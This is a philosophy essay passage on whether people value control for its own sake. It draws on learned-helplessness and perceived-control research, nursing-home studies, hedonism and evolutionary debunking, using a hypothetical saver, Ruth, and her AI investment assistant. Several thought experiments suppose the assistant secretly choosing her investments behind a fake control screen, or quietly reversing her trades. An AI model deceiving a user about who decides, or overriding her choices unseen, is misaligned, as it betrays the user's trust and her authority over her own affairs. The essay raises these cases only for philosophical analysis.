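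The second experiment gives a debunker some support, since the rats got a benefit of control without having control. If the brain responds to detected control, anything that triggers the detector should work, and a convincing illusion of control might trigger it as well as a drug does. But nobody knows whether the drugged rats had anything like a belief that they were in control. The detector also responds to the difference between the two probabilities, so it detects whether an action really matters, and an illusion would have to trigger it falsely again and again.

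The protection can outlast the situation that produced it. Rats that had been able to control shocks were still protected a week later when a stronger rat defeated them, even though the defeat took place on a different floor with different experimenters. Rats that had this control when young were less affected by inescapable shocks eight weeks later, as adults. A person who has run her own affairs for decades might therefore cope well with handing over a few of them.

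### What control leaves unchanged

Real control over shocks prevents particular after-effects in rats, including passivity and exaggerated fear, but it doesn't calm the body or make the shocks less stressful overall. Baratta and colleagues report that escapable and inescapable shocks raise stress hormones to the same level for the same length of time. They also produce the same responses in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate. After either kind of shock, rats show less preference for sugar water and run less on an exercise wheel.

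In the early experiments, helplessness also wore off within two or three days. This was hard to explain under the original theory, because an animal that has learned that its actions are useless should remember it for longer. Under the newer theory, helplessness is brief because it comes from a change in the brainstem cells that reverses itself in a few days. Seligman and Maier's dogs were still helpless after a week, but they had also failed in the box on the first day, which may have prolonged the effect. Seligman and Groves (1970), in *Nontransient learned helplessness*, found that dogs were still helpless a week after several spaced sessions of inescapable shock, but only briefly helpless after a single session. A lasting loss of control may therefore do much more harm than a short one.

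Most of this work used male rats. Female rats learn to turn the wheel just as well, but control does not protect them. They appear to learn the response as a habit, through brain circuits that do not track whether an action makes a difference. When researchers shifted the females' learning to the circuits that males use, control protected them too. If people's brains work similarly, someone who has full control of her account but approves every trade by reflex may get no relief from that control.

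### Stress and control in people

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) extended the research to people. Participants who had heard unpleasant tones they could not stop, or had worked on problems with no solution, were then worse at escaping noise and solving anagrams. The effect carried over from one kind of task to the other, which suggests people had formed a general expectation, not just a habit specific to one task.

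Brain imaging studies have had mixed results on whether control reduces the brain's response to stress. In a study by Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, paired participants watched two circles drift around a screen and received a shock and a loud buzz whenever the circles touched. One member of each pair could end the shock and buzz by pressing a button repeatedly, while the other's button had no effect on how long they lasted. Control reduced activity in several regions involved in anxiety. It made no difference to skin conductance, a sweat-based measure of bodily arousal, which fits the finding that control leaves much of a rat's stress response intact. Some earlier imaging studies had found little or no reduction in the brain's response.

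A sense of control may also help people with stress that comes later. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 201 adults play a game in which they stopped a spinning wheel at the right moment, with settings that made them feel firmly in control. Another 94 watched relaxing videos. Both groups then faced a new task, which for some was a test of performance in front of others, known to be very stressful. Stress ratings rose by 12.8 points among the players and 20.6 points among the video watchers. But the players did control the wheel, and they also enjoyed winning. Fielder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether actual control or the feeling of it made the difference.

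### Controls that did nothing

To separate the feeling of control from actual control, experimenters have to give people control that they don't use or that doesn't exist. In the late 1960s, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played people bursts of loud noise at unpredictable times. They told some participants that a button would stop the noise, but asked them to press it only if they had to. People who left the button alone heard the same noise as people who had no button, but afterwards kept trying for longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

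In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel tested the effect of believing falsely that one has control. They told 40 people to react as soon as they felt a six-second shock. After ten shocks, they told half of them that faster reactions would shorten the remaining shocks, and told the others only that the shocks would be shorter. Everybody then received three-second shocks, however fast they reacted. The people who believed their reactions had shortened the shocks showed fewer spontaneous changes in skin conductance and reacted less strongly when a shock began. The false belief in control thus affected a bodily measure that real control did not affect in Limbachia's study, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

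In 1989, William Sanderson, Ronald Rapee and David Barlow had 20 patients with panic disorder breathe air enriched with carbon dioxide, which often sets off panic attacks. They told the patients that turning a dial would reduce the carbon dioxide whenever a light was on, but the dial actually did nothing. The light stayed on throughout for ten patients and never came on for the other ten. Two of the ten who thought they had control had a panic attack, compared with eight of the other ten. *Role of Fear and Safety Information* cites this as evidence that perceived control affects who panics.

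A larger experiment did not find the same benefit. *Instructional Set and Physiological Response to CO2 Inhalation* describes 37 panic patients. Some had a dial that really reduced the gas, some were reassured that the procedure was safe, and the rest received only standard information. The instructions made no difference to how many patients panicked. Reassurance made patients feel less breathless, but the abstract does not report this effect for the dial. With roughly a dozen patients per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect of control, but probably not one as large as Sanderson's. It is therefore uncertain how much a fake dial helps panic patients.

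Even a false promise of control can change brain activity. Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, showed 25 people an arrow before each of a series of sounds, many of them unpleasant. Some arrows signalled that pressing a button would affect how long the sound lasted, though it never did. Those arrows produced more activity in prefrontal and reward-related regions than arrows that signalled no control. The researchers did not ask participants how much control they felt, so the study cannot rule out that some stopped believing the arrows and became frustrated.

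In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) asked 130 people how much control they felt during a task. The researchers told everyone that pressing the right key would stop a series of shocks and bursts of noise, but the keys worked for only 50 people and did nothing for the other 80. Of those 80, 47.5% reported a medium or rising sense of control during the task. Across the whole sample, people who felt little control reported more helplessness than the rest, even after the researchers adjusted for whether their keys worked. Their mood also became more depressed than that of people with a medium sense of control.

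These results support the argument from relief less strongly than they may appear to. Feeling helpless and feeling that one has no control are nearly the same thing, so the first result is almost guaranteed. Neither actual nor perceived control made a clear difference to anxiety, the opposite of calm. The researchers also didn't decide who would feel in control, so people who were coping well for other reasons may have rated their control higher. They tried to strengthen some participants' confidence by telling them they coped with difficulties better than about 90% of people, but this had no effect. Actual control reduced the rise in unpleasant feelings among women but not men, the reverse of the pattern in rats.

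In the later study *Perceived control as a resilience factor*, Meier, Kollmann and colleagues (2026) gave useless keys to 116 men. Again, those who felt more in control felt less helpless. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol had also responded more flexibly during a different stressful task on another day. This suggests some people have a lasting tendency to feel in control, which goes along with handling stress well. It doesn't show that giving someone a fake control would produce the same benefits.

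### Control in nursing homes

People who give up control of their affairs can go without it for years, much longer than the minutes that laboratory stress lasts. Langer and Judith Rodin's 1976 experiment compared residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The home's administrator reminded 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. He offered them each a plant to look after and let them choose which night to see a film. He told the 44 residents on the other floor that the staff would take good care of them. Nurses gave these residents plants and watered the plants for them, and the staff assigned them a film night.

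Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin classed 93% of the residents who had received more responsibility as improved, and 71% of the others as worse. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents with more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others. Rodin and Langer reported this difference in 1977 as clearly greater than chance, but they had miscalculated, and their published correction described it as only marginal. If the experiment had made no difference to survival, chance would still have produced a gap this large nearly one time in ten. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the researchers assigned conditions to two floors, not to 91 individuals, and residents of the same floor share nurses, neighbours and infections.

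The improvement after three weeks is better evidence that something helped, but control was only part of what changed. The residents given more responsibility also had something to do and heard an encouraging speech. Their new choices were small but real, so the study doesn't show that a feeling of control alone would have been enough.

In another experiment, published in 1976, Richard Schulz had students visit residents of a retirement home. Of the 40 residents, some chose when the visits happened and how long they lasted. Others had no say but were told the times in advance. A third group got surprise visits, and the rest got none. The residents who controlled the visits and those who only knew when to expect them did equally well, and both did better than the other two groups. If the same is true of money, getting reports from the assistant on a reliable schedule might calm Ruth as much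 as picking her own investments would.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa traced the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. Those who had controlled or predicted the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. The decline may have come from losing control that residents had learned to expect. But residents who had only known the schedule declined too, so the loss of a predictable pleasure could explain it. In either case, giving people something they come to rely on and then withdrawing it may leave them worse off than never giving it. A placebo control carries this risk as long as its user might discover that it is a placebo.

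### The placebo-control test

None of these experiments tests whether calm is what people want from control. Sanderson's patients believed their dial worked, so they didn't knowingly accept a fake. Similarly, someone paid in counterfeit banknotes may be content until she tries to spend them, but that doesn't mean she only wanted to feel paid.

A proper test would have to offer people fake control openly. Suppose the assistant's maker offers Ruth two accounts. With the first, she chooses her own investments. With the second, the assistant chooses them, but a convincing screen makes it look as if she does, and she expects to retire with about $92,400 more. She must decide today, and afterwards she will forget the offer, believe she is choosing her own investments and never find out otherwise. Both accounts will make her feel equally in control and equally calm.

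If calm is all that Ruth wants from control, she should take the second account, which brings her just as much calm and more money. If she takes the first, she seems to want something that the feeling doesn't provide. The test isolates the premise that the stress experiments leave open. It also separates a wish for control from a wish for good results, because the second account is better in every respect except that Ruth doesn't really decide.

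A debunker can reply that Ruth's refusal would prove little. Imagining twenty years of being fooled is unpleasant now, and choosing the real account ends that feeling, so she may still be seeking calm. She may also be unable to believe the promise of secrecy, because in ordinary life deceptions tend to come out. And once she was using the screen, she wouldn't miss anything. In Meier's 2025 study, most people with a rising sense of control had working keys and most of those with a medium sense did not, but the two groups fared equally well.

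A critic can ask why the thought of being fooled would upset Ruth if she cared only about being calm, since she knows she will be calm with either account. The prospect of the fake seems to disturb her because she wants to decide, so her distress depends on the desire that the debunker is trying to explain away. If we treat every choice as a search for calm because the alternative is upsetting to imagine, no choice could count against the theory.

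But a thought can upset a person without revealing what they value. The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog droppings, though they knew it was fudge. Ruth's discomfort might be a similar reflex, learned over a lifetime in which people who deceived her also harmed her. To find out, someone would have to see whether it faded as she got used to the idea. Ruth's refusal would be good evidence for the critic, but it wouldn't settle the matter on its own.

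The argument from relief also doesn't easily explain why people want control when they have nothing to be relieved of. The participants who paid a few pence to choose between equally attractive lotteries were unlikely to be in distress. According to *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, young monkeys that could control when they received treats later coped better with stress than monkeys that received treats regardless of what they did. The same review says that perceived control can increase arousal and spur people to act, which would be odd if people wanted control because it is calming. A debunker could widen "calm" to include any good feeling that comes with control, but the theory would then be harder to test, even though it would cover more cases.

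### What the calm is about

In *Controllability and human stress* (1979), the psychologist Suzanne Miller proposes the minimax hypothesis to explain why control calms people. According to this hypothesis, someone who controls a danger attributes her relief to a stable cause, her own response, and so believes that she can keep the worst possible outcome within limits. This would explain why Glass and Singer's participants benefited from a button they never pressed, since they believed they could use it to keep the noise from becoming unbearable.

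If Miller is right, the calm comes from a belief about safety. A smoke alarm without a battery gives a householder the same peace of mind as a working one, as long as she doesn't know the battery is missing, but she bought it to avoid burning to death. Similarly, a saver who feels calm because she can sell her shares in a crash wants to be able to sell them. A fake sell button would calm her only by deceiving her about whether she can. The first premise of the argument from relief would then be false of her, even if the button calmed her.

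This reply does not show that Ruth wants control for its own sake. If she cares about limiting her losses, she has reason to hand over the account to anyone who would respond to a crash faster and more dependably than she would. Miller's hypothesis therefore supports the argument from redundancy as much as it weakens the argument from relief. The difference matters to Ruth because an assistant acting on the argument from redundancy would have to protect her savings, while one acting on the argument from relief would only have to keep her feeling in charge.

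### Finding out that a control is fake

Placebo controls are common outside the laboratory. In 2004, the *New York Times* reported that more than 2,500 of New York City's 3,250 pedestrian crossing buttons no longer did anything, although people still pressed them. In a 2003 survey by a trade paper for heating and cooling engineers, 51 of the 71 readers who replied said they had installed a dummy thermostat. These examples suggest that a fake can satisfy people for years. But these fakes are easy to sustain, because traffic lights change and office temperatures drift on their own, so the user's efforts often appear to work.

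When an outcome matters more, people and animals often notice that their control is fake, and then it brings no relief. The dogs in the hammock stopped pressing their panel after about 30 shocks. Limbachia and colleagues told people whose button did nothing to press it every time a wheel on the screen moved, but this group pressed it 132 times on average, compared with 173 times for people whose button worked. In Meier's 2025 study, just over half of the people with useless keys felt little control throughout.

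People's requests after such a discovery could help show whether they wanted control or only the feeling of it. Distress alone doesn't show this, because the discovery ends the calm as well as revealing the lack of control. An office worker who learns that her thermostat is a dummy might ask for one that works, or for a more convincing fake. Only the request for a fake would fit a desire for the feeling alone, and it is hard to imagine anybody making it. But she might ask for a working thermostat just because she is cold, so that request wouldn't prove that she wants control for its own sake.

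Research on having a say gives some more direct evidence. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set work goals for 179 students. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenters fixed the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some gave none. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. The feeling of control can't explain this second difference, because the students who spoke afterwards had no reason to feel in control. People evidently value being heard even when they know it gives them no control, though they value it more when they think it might.

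Pretending to give people influence may be worse than openly giving them none. For a 2012 article, Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel surveyed employees about what they call pseudo voice, where managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected this spoke up less and reported more conflict with colleagues. The survey can't show that the pretence caused the conflict, since managers who ignore their staff probably have other faults. But it fits the idea that people object to fake influence partly because of how they are being treated, which a more convincing pretence would not change.

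Some people tolerate control that is partly fake. In the experiment with abstract images, people's preference for choosing barely fell even when the computer overrode 30% of their picks. They may have wanted whatever control remained, or they may have enjoyed choosing whether or not it counted. Nothing in that experiment depended on the choice, so we can't infer from it how Ruth would react if the assistant quietly reversed a third of her trades.

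Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, suggest that teaching people to connect their actions with the results they want could help them feel more in control, and that this might help to treat or prevent depression. A sense of control based on that connection can survive being checked. So even someone who cares only about relief has a practical reason to prefer real control, at least where a fake is likely to be discovered. Whether an AI may offer placebo control that nobody would ever discover is a separate, ethical question.

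One version of the placebo-control test doesn't require anybody to forget. Each participant would bring a friend, who picks numbers for a lottery on a screen. The participant decides beforehand whether the machine will use the friend's numbers or secretly replace them with random ones that have the same chance of winning. If it replaces them, the friend also receives an extra dollar, supposedly for taking part. The friend feels equally in control either way and never learns which numbers were used. A participant who thinks only the feeling matters should take the dollar for her friend. If she turns it down, she may value her friend's actual control, or she may dislike deceiving a friend. The experimenter could estimate how strong the second motive is by offering other participants the same dollar for an equally secret lie about something trivial, such as who designed the screen.

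## Whether a desire that began as a means can become an end

A defender of the argument from redundancy could accept that people pay for control, know what it costs them and want it for its own sake, but still say that they came to want it because it was useful, so it matters only while it is useful. On this view, it was reasonable for Ruth to want to pick her own investments when nobody else could do it better, and it stopped being reasonable once she had the assistant. Experiments on what people will pay can't refute this view, because it is about what is good for Ruth, whatever she wants.

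### Wanting control and benefiting from it

In *In Defense of Happiness*, Matthew Silverstein (2000) argues that we can't infer what is good for people from what they want for its own sake. He defends hedonism about well-being, the view that happiness is the only thing that in itself makes a life go better for the person living it. He is responding to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in which most people turn down a lifetime of blissful simulated experiences, apparently because they want more than happiness.

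Silverstein agrees that people want more than happiness, but he thinks Nozick's argument relies on confusing two meanings of "matters". Something can matter to a person in the sense that she cares about it, or in the sense that it makes her life go better. Someone may care whether it rains today without being worse off if it does. Likewise, Ruth may care who picks her investments without being worse off when the assistant does it.

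Wanting something may not be good evidence that it would benefit us. Silverstein points out that people often get what they want and are no better off. Even something that nearly everyone wants, such as wealth, can be unnecessary for a good life. Wanting something for its own sake may not be reliable evidence either. Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes almost everybody crave them. The smokers want to smoke for its own sake, but they don't enjoy it, they neglect everything else, and they refuse a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for them.

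The example shows that people can want something for its own sake without benefiting from it. But these smokers are miserable and don't understand their craving, whereas Ruth may be glad that the decisions are hers even though she finds investing dull, and she has plenty of other interests. Silverstein himself accepts that we have to start from what people want when we ask what makes a life good, so her desire is still some evidence that control is good for her.

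The word "matters" has the same ambiguity in the argument from redundancy, whose first premise is that control matters to people only because of its good results. This could mean that people care about control only for its results, but the experiments on control premiums are evidence against that. It could also mean that control benefits people only through its results. The experiments don't count against this second reading, but it needs support from a theory of well-being such as hedonism. The past usefulness of control doesn't provide that support unless something connects the history of a desire to the value of its object.

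### Desires that happiness has trained

Silverstein tries to make this connection in the second half of his paper. He draws on the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, who think people's desires grow stronger when acting on them brings happiness and weaker when it brings unhappiness. For instance, someone who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it may come to want it for its own sake. She would then keep studying for a while even if she stopped enjoying it, though enough bad experiences would eventually put her off.

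Silverstein adds the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it. Experience therefore discourages people from pursuing happiness directly and leads them to want other things. Silverstein includes friendship and autonomy among these, and thinks people can end up wanting them more than happiness itself.

This gives the debunker a plausible story about Ruth. Since childhood, she has usually been happier with food, friends and jobs she chose than with those others chose for her. The assistant is an exception that nothing in her past has prepared her for. Silverstein similarly argues that people learned to want contact with reality because deception nearly always ended badly, so their horror of the experience machine is a poor guide to whether they would be worse off in it.

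He then makes the stronger claim that if happiness lies behind all our desires, the best explanation is that only happiness is good for us in itself. But whatever trains a desire need not be the reason its object is worth having. If a teacher's praise leads a pupil to care about correct proofs, for example, it doesn't follow that mathematics is worthwhile only for the praise.

*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) distinguishes inferential hedonism from reinforcement hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, people ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and they want other things because they believe those things will bring pleasure or prevent pain. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can want anything for its own sake, but such a desire lasts only if they associate it with pleasure. The pleasure may come from satisfying the desire or just from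 imagining its satisfaction. For example, a celibate monk can want sex all his life because he enjoys the thought of it.

The argument from relief needs something like inferential hedonism, at least about control, since it claims that people who want control really want a feeling. Silverstein's story supports only reinforcement hedonism. If that theory is correct, pleasure explains why Ruth still wants to decide, but she wants to decide for its own sake rather than for the pleasure.

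Garson prefers reinforcement hedonism partly because it fits the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson's theory that pleasure and pain keep an animal's goals in line with its body's needs. In one of Dickinson's experiments, researchers made a rat nauseous a few hours after it drank sugar water. The rat still went after the sugar water when it next had the chance. It lost interest only after it tasted the water again and immediately felt sick.

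If human desires change in a similar way, reading the assistant's record may do little to change what Ruth wants. She would have to feel the difference, and she probably won't. Her savings keep growing, so she sees her own decisions turn out well, and she never sees the larger sum she could have had. Reinforcement would then preserve her desire for control even though it costs her money.

Dickinson's theory is also a problem for Silverstein's stronger conclusion. If our desires point to happiness because happiness trained them, then happiness points to the needs of the body, because its function is to make our goals serve those needs. By the same reasoning, meeting bodily needs would be the only thing good for us, which no hedonist believes.

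Reinforcement hedonism may also be too simple, as Garson admits, because something other than pleasure may help sustain desires. Drug addicts can keep craving a drug long after it stops giving them much pleasure, although nobody has documented a person who strongly wants something and expects no pleasure from it. The mechanism that Cockburn and colleagues propose, in which good outcomes count for more when they follow a free choice, could work through felt pleasure or through a learning signal that people don't feel.

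### Money, virtue and the sea

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), is also a hedonist and starts from much the same psychology as Silverstein, but his account is more favorable to Ruth. He observes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. People want it for what it buys, but they come to associate it so closely with everything else they want that some would rather own it than spend it. Their desire for it can keep growing even as their desire for what it buys declines. Mill says much the same of power and fame.

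Mill thinks that when someone comes to want money for its own sake, money becomes part of that person's happiness, because having it makes them happy and failing to get it makes them unhappy. He doesn't treat this as a mistake. He thinks life would be poor if people could not acquire new sources of happiness like this, since the pleasures they start with are fewer and less lasting.

If control has become part of Ruth's happiness in this way, an assistant that takes over her account gives her more money but takes away something that makes her happy. A hedonist then can't dismiss her wish because it began as a means. He has to ask how unhappy she would be without control, how much happier the extra money would make her, and whether she would get used to the change.

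Ruth might well get used to not having control. Reinforcement hedonism predicts that her desire for it would fade if deciding for herself no longer gave her any pleasure, even in imagination. But that wouldn't prove that control had never mattered to her for its own sake. When a widower stops grieving, that doesn't show that his wife mattered to him only for the comfort she brought. A hedonist would say that Ruth's recovery makes her loss smaller because she is unhappy for less time, while someone who thinks control is good in itself would say that she has still lost something good, even though she no longer minds.

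Seventy years after Mill, in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives in general grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them. He called the remaining tie "historical, not functional", like that between a tree and its seed. A sailor may go to sea to earn a living, become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good craftsman can't bring himself to do sloppy work, even when it would earn him more. A student may take a course because it is compulsory or at a convenient hour, and end up devoting her life to the subject.

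Allport and Garson could both be right about the sailor. The need to earn a living no longer sustains his longing for the sea, but the pleasure of remembering it may. They disagree more clearly about Allport's example of a mother who never wanted her child but grew to love him. She stands by him even after he becomes a criminal and drains her savings. Garson could say she enjoys imagining him reformed. But Garson's theory becomes hard to test if an imagined pleasure can explain any desire that survives disappointment.

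Allport's evidence also supports the debunker somewhat. Alongside the craftsman and the sailor, he lists phobias, tics and stammering. One experimenter irritated rats' ears with a chemical. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no remaining irritation, but the treated rats were still making far more cleaning movements than other rats. In other research, rats kept taking a long, difficult route to a goal for a time after they had learned a short, easy one.

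A debunker would compare Ruth to the rats on the long route, and her defender would compare her to the craftsman. All of them keep doing something after it has stopped being useful, so we can't use Allport's principle to decide which comparison is better. Mill observes that people sometimes keep pursuing a thing out of habit when they no longer want it, and he denies that a habit gives us any reason to think its object good in itself. The craftsman differs from the rats because he can say what is good about careful work and be ashamed of doing it badly. Whether Ruth could say something similar about deciding for herself, once she knew where the desire came from, is a question about informed reflection.

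### Evolutionary purposes and personal purposes

The debunker may rely on evolution instead of Ruth's upbringing. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), Yudkowsky describes how people misread evolutionary explanations. They hear that the evolutionary purpose of anger is to increase reproduction, shorten this to "the purpose of anger is reproduction", and conclude that an angry man is unconsciously trying to have children. But a man who has just been punched in the nose has no such aim, even unconsciously. Anger exists because angry ancestors left more offspring, which is a fact about those ancestors and is not stored anywhere in his brain.

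The argument from redundancy can go wrong in the same way if a debunker concludes, from the good results that control brought Ruth's ancestors, that good results are what she wants.

*The Evolutionary-Cognitive Boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2009) recommends drawing a sharp line between evolutionary reasons for behaviour and reasons in a person's mind. The difference has observable consequences. *Adaptation Executors*, by Yudkowsky and Grognor, points out that if human taste aimed at reproductive success, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. A purpose in someone's mind, by contrast, does respond to new facts. If Ruth had wanted control only to get money, her desire would have ended when she came to believe the assistant's record.

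Some motives are harder to classify as means or ends. People easily learn to fear heights, probably because falls killed many of their ancestors. A solid railing reduces the fear but often doesn't remove it, even in someone who is sure the railing will hold. The desire for control may be similar. People betting on quiz questions gave up control when they thought the odds were clearly against them, but they would have done the same if they had a fixed but limited liking for control itself.

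Yudkowsky's distinction doesn't answer Silverstein directly, because the conditioning Silverstein describes happens in Ruth's own brain during her lifetime. But her past successes may have caused her to want control without being what she now wants. The distinction also doesn't show that she is right to want it. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky leaves each person to decide what eating chocolate means according to their own moral philosophy, and we could say the same of deciding for oneself.

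### Values that work only if people hold them for their own sake

Sometimes a thing's usefulness is a reason to value it for its own sake, though so far the usefulness of control has seemed at best irrelevant to whether control matters in that way. Mill thinks virtue is an example. He says it became valuable because it promotes happiness, but that people are in the state of mind most conducive to general happiness only if they love virtue for itself, even on occasions when it does no good. Rawlette (2010) similarly suggests in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us* that if people are happiest when they treat some things besides pleasure as ends, hedonism itself may justify treating them that way.

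Parental love shows why this might be so. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that natural selection could have made parents look after their children either by making them care about the children's welfare, or by making them care only about their own pleasure and enjoy looking after children. Parents of the second kind would stop if they no longer believed that child care was pleasant, so direct concern is more reliable. The philosopher Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply rooted that no evidence could change it. Garson answers that the pleasure-seeking parent would still depend on an extra belief that could fail to develop, so direct concern keeps a small advantage.

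The philosopher Bernard Williams used this kind of reasoning to defend sincerity in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He imagined a simple society whose members need to pool what they know, since each of them sees things that the others miss. A hunter who has found a good spot may do better by keeping it secret while he benefits from what others tell him. If people valued sincerity only for what it gained them, they would abandon it in cases like this, and nobody could rely on anyone else's word. Sincerity therefore lets people pool what they know only if they value it for its own sake. Williams added that they must also be able to make sense of valuing it by connecting it with other things they value, such as trust and friendship.

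This is a vindicating genealogy, an account of a value's origin that strengthens people's reasons for holding it. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who develops Williams's idea in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), calls such values self-effacing, because they are useful only if people hold them for reasons other than their usefulness. Treating such a value as important only while it is useful is therefore self-defeating. People who did so would be sincere only when sincerity was useful to them, and would lose most of the benefits of being trusted.

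Control may be a value of this kind, since one of its functions is to help people acquire skills. A child who only wanted her shoes tied would let her father do it, because he is faster, and she would take longer to learn. Wanting to do it herself, for no further reason, makes her practise. But an adult can foresee the benefits of practice, so she can learn a skill as a means to something else, and Ruth doesn't want to learn to invest in any case.

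A better candidate is the protection a person gets when others know she wants control. Suppose Ruth's sister keeps making decisions for her without asking, and each decision leaves Ruth $50 worse off. Ruth could get a decision reversed by objecting, but the quarrel would be as bad for her as losing $200. If she cares only about results, she won't object to any single decision, and after twenty decisions she will have lost $1,000.

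If both sisters know that there will be exactly twenty decisions, Ruth has no reason to object to the first to discourage her sister from making the rest. When the twentieth comes, there are no later decisions to discourage, so she has no reason to object. Her sister knows this, so objecting to the nineteenth wouldn't prevent the twentieth, and Ruth has no reason to object to the nineteenth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first. Reinhard Selten described this pattern in 1978 as the chain-store paradox.

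Now suppose being the one who decides is worth an extra $160 to Ruth each time. Objecting gains her $50 + $160 = $210, more than the $200 it costs, so she would object even to the last decision. If her sister knows this and wants to avoid quarrels, her sister asks first. Ruth keeps her $1,000 and never has to quarrel. She gets this protection because she cares about control beyond its results, and she couldn't get it by caring only about the $1,000.

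The parallel with sincerity is imperfect. Laws, contracts and a convincing bluff can also keep people from interfering, so valuing control for its own sake is helpful but perhaps not necessary. Valuing it also protects Ruth against people who would overrule her if they could get away with it, and her assistant doesn't want to overrule her. She can't safely make an exception for everyone who seems trustworthy, because dishonest people would then have a reason to seem trustworthy. But she can make one for a delegate whose record she has checked and whom she can dismiss. The genealogy therefore supports her wish to have the final say much better than her wish to pick every fund.

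Control comes closer to meeting Williams's second condition. People can connect deciding for themselves with other things they value, such as taking responsibility, keeping promises and being able to call an achievement their own. These connections would remain even if nobody tried to overrule anyone again. But they are stronger for some decisions than for others, and choosing between two index funds has little to do with any of these values.

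### Sugar, children, curiosity and money

Of the other desires that began as means, the desire for sugar is the comparison with control that most favours the debunker. Someone who drinks diet lemonade doesn't feel cheated of the calories for which the taste evolved. Yudkowsky likes the taste of chocolate, and he would be equally happy to have either the chocolate or his own body chemistry changed so that chocolate tasted as good and did him no harm.

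A substitute works only if it provides what the person wants. In 2020, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar water and artificially sweetened water. The mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water, because sensors in the gut detect sugar and signal the brain. A sweetener satisfies a desire for a sweet taste, but it may not satisfy a desire for sugar's other effects.

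Love of one's children has at least as clear an evolutionary function as a taste for sugar. In 1989, Charles Crawford and colleagues asked Canadians to judge how much parents would grieve for children who died at different ages. The answers fitted the number of offspring that a child of each age could expect to have among the !Kung, a foraging people in southern Africa, better than they fitted the number for modern Canada. Yet no parent would accept a healthier and cleverer child as a replacement, because parents love a particular child rather than whichever child best serves some function. Adoptive parents love children who don't carry their genes, and nobody thinks their love matters less for that, so a desire can matter even when it no longer serves the function it evolved for.

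Curiosity is more like control. It presumably evolved because knowledge is useful, but people are also curious about dinosaurs and distant galaxies. Sidgwick thought the greatest pleasures of study go only to people whose curiosity makes them forget themselves, which suggests that curiosity works best as an end. Whether an AI can satisfy it depends on what the person wants. Someone who wants to know who won an election loses nothing when the AI tells her. But if she is halfway through a crossword, the AI spoils it by filling in the correct answers, because she wanted to find them herself.

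The miser is the least flattering comparison for Ruth. He began saving because he was poor, and now he wants the money itself. A guaranteed income for life would give him all the security he once saved for, but it wouldn't satisfy him, just as a replacement child wouldn't satisfy a parent. Even so, most of us would rather help him care less about his hoard than enlarge it. He loses comfort, health and friends because of his desire, and he can say little in favour of money he will never spend. Mill would add that a love of money, power or fame often makes people a danger to others, so he tolerates such desires only until they do more harm than good.

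A substitute is acceptable when it provides everything the person wants from the original. It is acceptable for the dieter and the person following the election, but not for the parent, the crossword solver or the miser. When a substitute leaves something out, how much the loss matters depends on what is good about the missing thing and how the desire affects the rest of the person's life. That is why the miser's loss seems less serious than the parent's. The desire's original function doesn't settle any of these cases.

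The desire for control itself, rather than for good results, is most like the crossword solver's, since the assistant can't do Ruth's deciding for her. For people who want only a good pension and no worries, the assistant is like a good sweetener. Some of the participants who never gave up money for control may be such people. Control is also easier to trade than a child. Ruth could hand over her investments, keep the decisions about her home and medical care, and feel she had made a good trade.

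She would resemble the miser if she held on to every decision no matter how much it harmed her. Keeping the account leaves her with about 17% less at retirement than she could have had, but still more than twice what she started with. If she were losing her home because she wouldn't let anyone else touch her savings, her friends would have good reason to worry about what her desire for control was doing to her life, however useful that desire had once been.

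## Whether the evolutionary argument undermines other values too

Even if Ruth wants control for its own sake, and her desire is more like a parent's love than a miser's greed, she could be wrong to think that control is worth having. The argument from origin raises this doubt because selection might have given her that belief even if it was false. But selection also shaped most of the other things people value, including the comfort her assistant could buy her with an extra $92,400.

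### What the argument takes for granted

Kahane reduces evolutionary debunking to two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. If both are true, the belief is unjustified.

The causal premise requires an off-track process that leaves no room for anything that leads to the truth, so identifying a cause of a belief isn't enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had good reasons to believe it. A belief that began for bad reasons can also gain good ones later. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if they did, the disease might have prompted Marx to look for good reasons, and those reasons might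 have kept him convinced.

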